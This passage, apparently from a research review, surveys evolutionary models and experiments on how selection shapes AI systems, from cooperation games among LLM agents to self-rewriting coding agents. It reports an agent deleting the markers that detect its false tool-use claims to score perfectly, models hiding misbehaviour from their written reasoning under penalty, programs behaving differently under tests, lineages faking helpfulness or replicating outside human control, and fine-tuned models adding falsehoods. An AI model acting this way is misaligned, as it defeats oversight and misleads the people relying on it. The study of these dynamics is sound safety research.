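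The model assumes that capability and deception are independent. Deception should spread faster than in the model if the skills that make a system capable also make it a better deceiver, and more slowly if deception takes effort that would otherwise go into the work. Harris also leaves out communication between systems, their reactions to human behaviour, and merging. Real lineages exchange traits through merging, distillation and shared text, so a tree whose branches never rejoin isn't an accurate family history.

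### Help as insurance

Harris assumes that more capable systems get more computing power, so useful systems have an advantage from the start. Lo and Zhao, who began from Butler's guess that dependent machines would be kind, instead assume that helping people reduces a system's own growth, and they ask what could offset that loss.

In each generation, every instance either puts all its resources into replication (the "self-directed action") or gives up a fraction c of those resources to provide a service to people, such as public-health work or maintaining shared infrastructure. Instances in the same lineage inherit the same probability of helping. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year.

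Occasionally a single flaw, power failure or shutdown stops every instance in the lineage, because they all share weights and infrastructure. People then decide which instances to restore. Helping others puts the lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times, but it leads to a better recovery after a disaster if people can tell helpful instances from self-directed ones.

Suppose a lineage that never helps multiplies by 1.5 in a normal generation, helping reduces that factor by 10%, and a shock occurs in 2% of generations. After a shock, people restore every helpful instance and no others.

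| Share of instances that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a shock | Average growth per generation over the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Extinct at the first shock |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 39.4% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 41.3% |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 39.5% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 34.2% |

Growth compounds across generations, so the right average is the geometric mean, which is zero if any generation's growth factor is zero. The lineage that never helps therefore loses in the end, even though it grows fastest in normal generations. The lineage in which 20% help does best because it gives up just enough growth in normal generations to protect itself against bad ones.

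Dependence on people is not enough to produce this result. Suppose AI systems help make people richer, and people respond by repairing every AI system more thoroughly. A lineage that never helped would get the same repairs without using resources to help, and it would outgrow the helpful ones. Selection therefore favours help only if people direct their support towards the systems that provide it, a condition Butler's guess left out.

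### How accurate people need to be

Lo and Zhao measure the accuracy of human targeting by s. People restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to repair itself, and a stands for its own repair capacity as a fraction of human capacity. With no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

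f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shock. The formula applies when s is above one half. A result below zero means that no instances help, and a result above one means that all of them do. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. The middle term subtracts for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, and the last term subtracts for self-repair, which makes human help less valuable.

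With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of targeting | Self-repair, as a share of human capacity | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 14.6% |
| 90% | None | 7.75% |
| Below about 85.5% | None | 0% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | Above about 6.3% | 0% |
| 100% | Above about 20.4% | 0% |

An accuracy of 85% isn't enough here. Shocks are rare and helping is a disadvantage in every normal generation, so AI systems do better by not helping, even if that leaves them only a modest chance of getting human repairs.

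Suppose that in normal times people also give extra resources to the instances they judge helpful, with the same accuracy s. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 5% of an instance's normal output raises the favoured share from 7.75% to about 21%. A reward of 12.5% makes helping worthwhile in every generation, so selection favours lineages that always help. In general, this happens when (2s − 1) times the reward is at least as large as the cost of helping. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for help between relatives.

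These rewards are the closest thing in the three models to Cowen's contracts. Customers already pay for work they can see, and for such work the reward probably exceeds the cost. This suggests that the low percentages in the table apply to help that nobody pays for at the time, such as refraining from a shortcut that no customer would notice.

The first of the insurance result's two weak points is the time involved. A shock probability of 2% means one shock every 50 generations on average, or every 12 to 50 years. If two lineages started at the same size, then after 50 normal generations one that never helped would be about 2.7 times as large as one in which 20% helped. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, a population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its favoured share. That is at least 150 years, and the AI industry is unlikely to stay the same for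 that long.

The other weak point is the assumption that instances act independently, which allows a lineage to spread its risk. If all the instances of a lineage make the same choice in each generation, a mixture of helping and not helping no longer protects it, and selection favours either constant help or none. With the same shock probability and cost, and no self-repair, selection would favour constant help only if targeting were at least 99.4% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it would favour no help. Instances running from the same weights under similar instructions might well behave alike, so 7.75% may be optimistic.

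### Losing the need for people

Self-repair is fixed in the formula, but selection can increase it. Lo and Zhao let a lineage spend resources on its own recovery instead of on helping people. At 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, each unit a lineage spends on help yields eight times as much recovery as one human repair. If the same unit yielded more when spent on backups, selection would eliminate help. The switch is abrupt, so a small improvement in backup technology could take a population from some help to none.

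Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can repair only a limited number of systems after a shock, so each instance's share of human help shrinks as the population grows. With 90% accuracy and self-repair at 5% of human capacity, selection favours a helpful share of 1.6%. If the AI population then grew by about 27% while human repair capacity stayed the same, the favoured share would drop to zero.

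People may also stop inspecting AI systems, because inspection takes effort and everyone benefits when the systems behave better, including those who never inspect them. Lo and Zhao show that in the example without self-repair, help disappears unless more than about 71% of people target their support, even if those people never make a mistake. If the benefits are entirely public, the inspectors die out because only they make the effort.

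This part of the argument is less persuasive. In the model, children inherit their parents' habit of inspecting or not inspecting, and inspectors leave fewer descendants. The free-rider problem is real, but people have other ways of solving it. Governments, for example, pay inspectors from taxes, so the habit doesn't need to spread through families.

### How penalties can favour faking

People can also restrict systems that misbehave. Lo and Zhao model this separately, without shocks or rewards. If people judge a system to be self-directed, a penalty removes a fraction of the copies it would otherwise leave. Lineages can respond by carrying on as before, by actually helping, by spending resources to look helpful, or by spending resources to replicate outside human control.

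In the worked example, helping reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15% and escaping by 20%. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten, in either direction, but faking always fools them. The table shows each type's growth compared with that of an unpunished self-directed system.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
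| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Faking |

Real help wins out over faking only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. A weaker penalty, such as 10%, doesn't make helping worthwhile. Under a stronger one, such as 90%, helpful systems lose more growth than fakers do, because helping itself slows their growth and inspectors sometimes punish them by mistake.

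The upper limit exists because inspectors make errors. If they misjudged one instance in twenty instead of one in ten, helping would beat faking and escaping at any penalty, even 100%. More accurate inspection is therefore safer than harsher punishment. But the whole range assumes that faking help burdens a system more than real help does. If faking imposed a 5% burden and real help a 10% burden, no penalty would favour real help, however accurate the inspectors were with everyone else.

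Some experimental evidence supports the danger. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving, but their reasoning no longer showed it. This happened during training, so it shows how a penalty can produce concealment but not that concealment spreads across a population of competing systems.

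Even when penalties establish real help, the effect may not last after they end. Suppose people stop penalising self-directed systems and restore all systems equally after shocks. If helping makes a fully helpful lineage shrink by 5% relative to a self-directed rival in each AI generation, and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the lineage falls to about 8% of its former relative size within one human generation. The decline is much slower if people keep directing repairs towards helpful systems. In three such simulated cases, the helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although it was heading for a long-run level between 20% and 48%. Good behaviour soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

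### Enough help for people to survive

The share of help that is best for an AI lineage need not be enough for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at its own steady rate, helpful AI activity adds to that rate, and self-directed activity subtracts from it. Both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to their strength, people need the helpful share to be above:

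β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the benefit of a unit of helpful activity and β₋ is the harm from a unit of self-directed activity. If the two are equal, at least half of all AI activity has to be helpful. If β₊ is nine times β₋, 10% is enough. With 90% accuracy and self-repair at 5% of human capacity, selection favours only 1.6% helpful activity, which is too little in both cases. If AI can also outgrow the human population without human repairs, people eventually die out in the model.

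AI systems that can't repair themselves are less dangerous. As the human population shrinks, it becomes less able to restore AI, so each shock does more damage to the AI population. The AI's harmful influence then weakens and people recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI that depends entirely on human repairs can't drive the human population to zero, even when it helps too little for people to thrive.

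When AI can partly repair itself, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories with the same starting point but different shocks. In 52% of them, help reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one such history, five shocks struck during the first human generation and held the AI population back while the human population grew. In a history with only one early shock, the AI population expanded too quickly and the human population declined towards extinction.

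The direction of these effects is plausible, but Lo and Zhao assume the equation for human growth and don't derive it from any account of how AI activity would change food supplies, incomes or birth rates. They also make the strong assumption that every unit of self-directed activity is harmful. A program that only copies itself on idle computers may harm nobody until it competes for something people need.

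### Faster adaptation and wrong targets

Both of the models so far concern which traits win in the long run. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how quickly a population reaches the best behaviour after its environment changes, and compare three mechanisms:

- Darwinian: each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and better-adapted lineages grow faster.
- Lamarckian: individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned, as in fine-tuning.
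- Agent-directed: a system also generates several variants of itself, keeps the best one and learns from there.

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and it is the same one for everyone. A lineage grows fastest if the fraction of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success. If action A succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose A. A lineage in which everyone chose A would die out the first time A failed.

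The cost of getting the fraction wrong is the growth that the lineage loses per generation:

loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the chance that A succeeds and f is the fraction choosing it. This quantity is called relative entropy, and it measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Lo and Zhao start with a population suited to a success rate of 40%, then raise the rate to 60%. The old behaviour now loses about 0.081 per generation, so the best-adapted lineage grows about 8% faster. When the rate changes, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour.

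In 200,000 simulated histories, learning closed 10% of the remaining gap in each generation, and each variant in the agent-directed case closed a random amount of up to 50%. The table gives the average number of generations before the loss fell to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
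| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Under Darwinian evolution, most of the time passes before the rare lineage becomes common. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, it would never appear, because the model has no mutation. The other mechanisms don't need such an individual, since existing lineages can improve.

Inherited learning isn't always faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run. With these numbers, it has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to be faster as behaviour nears the best possible. Slower learning improves the badly adapted lineage enough to survive, so selection removes it more slowly, but the lineage stays short of the best behaviour for a long time.

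Each additional variant helps less than the one before. When each variant can close at most half of the gap, even an unlimited number can only halve it before learning begins. If search uses a lot of resources, a system should therefore conserve them by trying fewer variants on hard problems, where each attempt achieves little.

All of this assumes that the system's evaluator uses the right target. Suppose that the best fraction is 60% but a faulty test gives its highest score to 80%. A population starting at 40% passes through 60% on its way to 80%, so its real results improve at first and then get worse, while its test score improves throughout. At about 78%, the lineage is losing as much growth as it did at 40%, and by 80% it is losing more.

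Faster search leaves less time to notice the mistake. With learning alone, the lineage would pass the best point after about seven generations and be worse off than at the start after about 28. With one variant per generation, it would typically pass the best point after about two generations and be worse off than at the start after about seven. Adding more variants would speed this up further without correcting the target.

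Selection can correct the mistake, since the rare lineage with the right behaviour grows faster in reality, but that lineage needs roughly 90 generations to make up half of the population. A smaller error takes longer to correct because the better lineage has a smaller advantage. If the test rewarded 70% instead of 80%, that lineage would need around 400 generations.

The correction works only because lineages in this model grow according to their real success, not their test scores. If companies also used the faulty test to distribute computing power, selection would push in the same wrong direction as search. Lo and Zhao mention a test that failed in this way when one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-rewriting agents achieved a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect false claims about using tools. That test was automatic, so objective criteria may reduce selection for deceiving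 human judges, as Harris suggests, but still reward systems that tamper with the evidence.

### Why the answers differ

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao on coevolution | Lo and Zhao on adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system multiply | Computing power that people hand out | Its own output, plus human repairs and rewards | Success in the real environment |
| Does helping people pay? | Yes, but deceiving them may pay too | Only if people target their support | The model doesn't include it |
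| Where new behaviour comes from | Systems design their successors | No new types arise | Learning and search |
| What people do | Apply a fixed rule | Respond to AI, and grow or decline with it | Supply a target, which may be wrong |
| Main danger | People reward what merely looks good | AI no longer needs human support | Search pursues the wrong target |

The most important disagreement is over whether helping people makes an AI system more likely to spread. Harris's assumption fits abilities that customers can see and will pay for, while Lo and Zhao's fits restraint and honesty that nobody observes. A commercial AI system has traits of both kinds, so each model could be right about some of its traits. The system could get steadily better at its visible work while its unobserved conduct got worse.

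The models also differ in how much control people keep. In Harris's model, people control computing power throughout, which makes it a breeder scenario, but deception still spreads. This weakens Boudry and Friederich's case that domestication protects people but doesn't refute it, because deception would decline if breeders caught enough of the deceivers. In Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution, systems can move towards an ecosystem scenario as they learn to repair themselves, and people lose influence as the systems need them less for repairs.

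None of this supports a figure such as Hendrycks's 80%. The models include the human choices that Cowen asked for, and in them those choices can favour either helpful or harmful traits, depending on numbers that nobody has measured. They treat contracts crudely, as a fixed reward or penalty. A system in these models can't negotiate or anticipate how people will respond.

All three papers are preprints, and none is calibrated to empirical data. Lo and Zhao note that they have no record of past failures to estimate the shock probability from. To see how much their model of coevolution depends on its inputs, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. Without rewards in normal times or any self-repair, selection favoured enough help for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. With a reward of 20% of normal output, the figure was 36.4%. They warn against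 reading these percentages as probabilities, because the ranges are assumptions.

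## Experiments with evolving populations of AI agents and programs

In an experiment, researchers can measure how much a trait helps its carriers spread, instead of assuming it as they do in a mathematical model. They put competing variants in a computer, set the rules by which the variants multiply, and count what remains after many generations. The results hold only for those rules, so the main question about each experiment is how closely its rules resemble the way real AI systems spread.

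### Digital organisms

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying, 80-instruction program into a simulated computer called Tierra. It occasionally altered an instruction at random and deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Ray set no goal for the programs, so Tierra was closer to an ecosystem scenario than most later experiments were.

In Tierra, programs only 45 instructions long soon evolved without anyone designing them. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites reproduced quickly because they had less to copy, but they couldn't reproduce without hosts. Hosts that resisted them evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Tierra's programs were far simpler than any modern AI system, but they show that selection for copying alone can produce exploitation without any intelligence.

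Most researchers set a goal, and evolved programs sometimes meet it in ways nobody wanted. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's distinctive inputs, so they passed. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, organisms evolved that randomly used their faster copying method only some of the time, and some of these passed too.

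A population can therefore evolve to behave differently during tests even if its members understand nothing. This requires only a detectable difference between test and normal conditions, and a rule that deletes whatever fails the test.

### Strategies passed between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language models play a donation game. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, every donor decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so recipients couldn't reciprocate directly. But donors saw what the recipient gave in the previous round and a short chain of earlier donations by that recipient's partner and others.

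The richer half of the agents then survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. The agents vary only in their short written strategies, which new agents inherit as text, while the model's weights never change.

An agent that gives nothing keeps more for itself, so generosity can spread only if generous agents receive more from others. In the standard theory, refusing to help stingy agents protects cooperation when:

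q × b > c

Here c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit to the recipient, and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Recipients in this game get twice what the donor gives, so q must be above 50%. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with reputation in place of kinship. Meeting it isn't quite enough for stable cooperation. While nobody is stingy, agents that help everyone do just as well as agents that check records, and if they become common, stingy agents can spread again. Donors must also excuse an agent that refused to help a stingy one. To do that, they need to know about the recipient's earlier partner too, which is why Vallinder and Hughes showed them a chain of donations.

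Cooperation increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five with GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation rose before collapsing. The first generation's generosity may have affected the outcome. In Claude's three successful runs, that generation gave away 50 to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two unsuccessful runs. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

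Selection and transmission, the two parts of the Price equation, both seem to have contributed to the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. In the best Claude run, selection increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. One Claude strategy from the first generation began with a donation of 40%, and one from the tenth began with 62%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 20% and 6%. Vallinder and Hughes call the evidence on transmission anecdotal because they didn't test new agents against a fixed population.

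In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's wealth. Populations of Claude agents became richer on average, although they used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14.29% and became much poorer. Shortening the visible record to one round weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated the small gains among Gemini agents.

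Users of real assistants also copy successful prompts, so this kind of inheritance is realistic. But the experiment used models from 2024 and never mixed models from different companies. It also replaced half the population at fixed times, whereas real users switch at different times and for many reasons.

### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but over many rounds players can punish a partner who defects.

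In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), researchers asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and then turn them into computer programs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three prompt styles for each.

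Each population has 12 agents, all using strategies from one model. Their matches last 1,000 rounds. At each step of the simulated evolution, a high-scoring agent is more likely to leave a copy, which replaces another agent. The copy inherits its parent's attitude exactly. A run continues for as many generations as it takes for all 12 agents to share one attitude. Under drift alone, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population, so any difference from that share suggests selection.

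| Starting population | Random errors in play | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Aggressive takeovers observed, across 12 combinations of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third aggressive | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| One third aggressive | 10% of moves | 33% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 10% of moves | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggression in every case. In populations with equal numbers of each attitude, cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral agents took over slightly more often in the other two. Cooperative agents did well because their partners rewarded cooperation. With strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, two cooperative agents earned about 2.98 points each per round, while an aggressive agent earned 1.89 against a cooperative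 one and 1.00 against another aggressive one.

Errors weakened this advantage, because an accidental defection can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise have cooperated. With errors, aggression did better than chance for three of the twelve combinations, all with Google's Gemini models. The highest figure was 77%, but two thirds of the agents in those populations were aggressive at the start, so selection and luck together added only about ten percentage points.

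Aggressive agents also did better when the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, takeovers by aggressive agents rose from 2% to 23% in populations that started with equal numbers and made no errors. But after the rewriting, two aggressive agents paired with each other earned 2.43 points each instead of 1.00, which was possible only if they cooperated much of the time. A takeover by these agents would therefore do far less harm than one would expect from their label.

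In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros instead let models from the three companies compete directly with each other and with classic strategies written by people. The models chose every move, making almost 32,000 decisions in seven tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance that a match would end after each round from 10%, which gave an average match of ten rounds, to 75%, which gave an average of 1.3. In one tournament they kept adding a player that moved at random, so that the population wouldn't settle. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, they found Google's models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative.

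GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donation game, but the newer GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four in Zúñiga Bolívar's study. The change could come from differences between the models or between the games, so it would be a mistake to treat cooperativeness as a fixed trait of each company's lineage.

### From pairs to crowds

AI assistants often share a resource with thousands of others and can't tell which one is misusing it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users, each of whom picks one of three models and tells it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. In each generation, the assistants play in groups, using strategies the models wrote beforehand. Each user then compares results with one other user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction.

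The simulation used three games and ran for 2,000 generations, with 100 repetitions. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back only if enough of them show restraint. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. A welfare score of 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

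| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because it changes how much a player loses by contributing. A player who puts one unit into the public fund gets back 2 units divided by the size of the group, for a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

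Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, on average one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. These groups do very well, so other users copy their members. An entirely collective group of 64 would occur by chance about once in 18 quintillion groups, so groups of that size vary too little for this kind of group selection to have much effect.

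Selection within each generation was mild. When one user had the highest possible payoff and the other the lowest, the chance of copying the more successful user was only 73%, compared with 50% when both had done equally well. Selfishness still came to dominate large groups over many generations. Willis and colleagues found that the results depended on the strength of selection, but larger groups remained riskier throughout.

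The selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common choice in two of the three games with large groups, reaching 80% of users in the collective risk game. Yet this was the model whose aggressive strategies did worst in Zúñiga Bolívar's tournament, where a victim could retaliate against the partner that had defected. In Willis and colleagues' games, an agent sees only how many others cooperated, so it can't punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators. So whether selfishness spreads depends on both the model and what agents can find out about one another.

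Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing to collect training data, overloaded small code-hosting sites. But their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching assistants, and real users rarely know how well other people's assistants perform. The owner of a real shared service can also identify heavy users and limit their access. The results are best read as a warning about anonymous systems without such controls.

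### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves, is a clear example of a breeder scenario. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple agent built around an existing language model. The model's weights stayed fixed while the surrounding code varied, including the agent's tools and the way it organised its work.

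In each of 80 iterations, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The researchers' program then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The agents can't change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

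The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On another test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gains carried over to conditions not used in selection, so the agents had acquired tools and methods that were useful beyond a single test. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When a newer language model replaced the original one, that agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same new model.

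The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. Zhang and colleagues also tried always building on the latest working version, without an archive, and this did worse. Their results support Harris's suggestion that a temporary loss of fitness can lead to a better design.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues addressed the language model's tendency to sometimes claim it had used a tool, such as one for running tests, when it hadn't. They selected agents by scoring how well they prevented these false claims, and ran the system for 150 iterations. One agent, from a lineage that kept better records of tool use and removed false claims from the output, scored 1.67 out of 2 with a genuine but partial fix. The agent that Lo and Zhao mention scored the full 2 after only two modifications, but it continued to make false claims. It had deleted the markers used to detect them,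 against its instructions.

Keeping only the highest scorer would have preserved the agent that cheated and discarded the one that made an honest repair. The archive kept both, and the researchers discovered the difference by reading the code. They had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and report that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The example comes from one run scored on three tasks, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such cheating would occur.

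*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent, and it should help when a mediocre agent has excellent offspring. It would not by itself eliminate cheating, because the descendants could inherit the same trick and score well too.

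AI companies could use similar methods on their own coding agents, so these results apply more directly than those from simple games. But the experiments ran in isolated environments with a fixed language model, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The experiments show what happens when people choose the test and control the copying, but they are much weaker evidence about systems that spread by themselves.

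### Training to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition without a population of models. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news event, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

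Messages compete in this experiment, but no model leaves more successors than another. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training under a competitive reward, not the effect of selection among models.

The table shows the results of training with text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent a product or spread disinformation.

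| Task | Model | Gain in wins | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

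Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, which is the 188.6% increase the paper is best known for. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results don't belong together because the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama gained 6.3 points while misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms.

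The results also don't establish that deception caused the gains. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, and Llama's social media posts became more successful while disinformation fell. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten comparisons, but they had only three versions of each model for each task, the original and two trained ones. A better test would compare how often honest and false messages from the same model won. It would also help to compare the trained models with one fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, since fine-tuning itself might make a model less careful.

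The gains carried over to real people in one test. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. A company that chose its sales model by such a test would be selecting among models, and it would probably pick the trained version, along with its extra misrepresentation.

El and Zou's audience saw only the message, so a false claim could win a sale without hurting later ones. Real customers receive the product, and someone who buys a silicone watch case and gets a plastic one may return it, write a bad review or avoid the seller next time. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors could see part of a recipient's record, and cooperation weakened when they saw less of it. An experiment that let buyers discover false claims and remember who made them could show whether honest models would then spread, and how often buyers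 would have to catch a lie for that to happen.

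## Ways to change what is selected

Experimenters can change the rules to influence which traits spread. Companies and governments can do the same with real AI systems, because they set many of the rules under which those systems spread. They can change how systems are copied, how they vary, what they inherit or how success is judged.

### Controlling copying

According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want a person to approve every deployment, including any attempt by an AI system to set itself up on a server. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that human control of copying must be centralised and must be "absolute and complete", because partial control favours whatever escapes it.

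Developers could build the approval step into their agents, and cloud companies could refuse to rent machines to a program without a responsible owner. The main drawback for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers would be delay. Central control of open-weight models would end free downloads and leave a few institutions in charge of the technology. It also wouldn't affect weights that thousands of people already have.

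Controls can stop an outbreak without blocking every attempt to spread. Suppose each copy of a self-spreading program tries to make three more. If controls stop 90% of attempts, each copy makes 0.3 new copies on average and the program dies out. But a variant that succeeds in half its attempts makes 1.5 and spreads. Imperfect controls therefore work as long as every variant averages fewer than one new copy per existing copy. They also reduce the number of copies in which a variant better at evading them could arise.

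### Limiting variation

Developers can restrict what new variants are able to do. Hendrycks suggests an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks the actions an agent is considering and blocks immoral ones. Because the module keeps working after release, it could stop an agent that behaved well only during tests.

The module makes the agent less useful whenever it blocks a harmless action, so a company under competitive pressure has a reason to loosen it. Selection could also favour agents whose harmful plans the module doesn't detect.

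Forcing a system to report its beliefs honestly has a similar weakness, because a system that wrongly believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass an honesty check. Hendrycks compares this to human self-deception, citing a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. If developers reject systems that honestly report danger, systems with convenient false beliefs will do better.

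### Tracking inheritance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also propose to "treat model variants as genetic material", according to their abstract as reproduced by The Living Library. This means recording where adapters and merged models came from and reviewing them before use. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for adapters, merged models, system prompts, memories, tools, reward models and deployment settings.

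With records of how models are related, someone who finds a fault in one model can see which relatives to test. Keeping these records is hardest for small developers, who have no staff for paperwork. Records that developers write themselves can also be wrong. Hugging Face already has records of model families, but many of its model cards contain automatically generated text.

Rana and Singh want every agent variant to carry a revocable digital signature. A signature shows who issued a file, but not how the model behaves, and revoking it affects only machines that check signatures.

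Records of which models were fine-tuned from which can also miss inherited traits. If a regulator restricted all models fine-tuned from a faulty one, a company could train an unrelated model on the faulty model's answers. A fault that shows in those answers might pass to the new model, even though its weights don't come from the faulty one. Rules on inheritance would therefore have to cover training data too, which is difficult when the data include much of the public web.

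Inheritance rules can also preserve traits that people want. Harris suggests that each self-designing program could propose itself as one of its possible successors, so that a good design isn't lost when the new ones are worse. This rule would preserve harmful designs just as well if they scored highly.

### Assessing whether a system can evolve

Rana and Singh's proposed "evolvability risk assessment" would examine several parts of the process together. It would ask whether an AI model and the tools around it have five properties:

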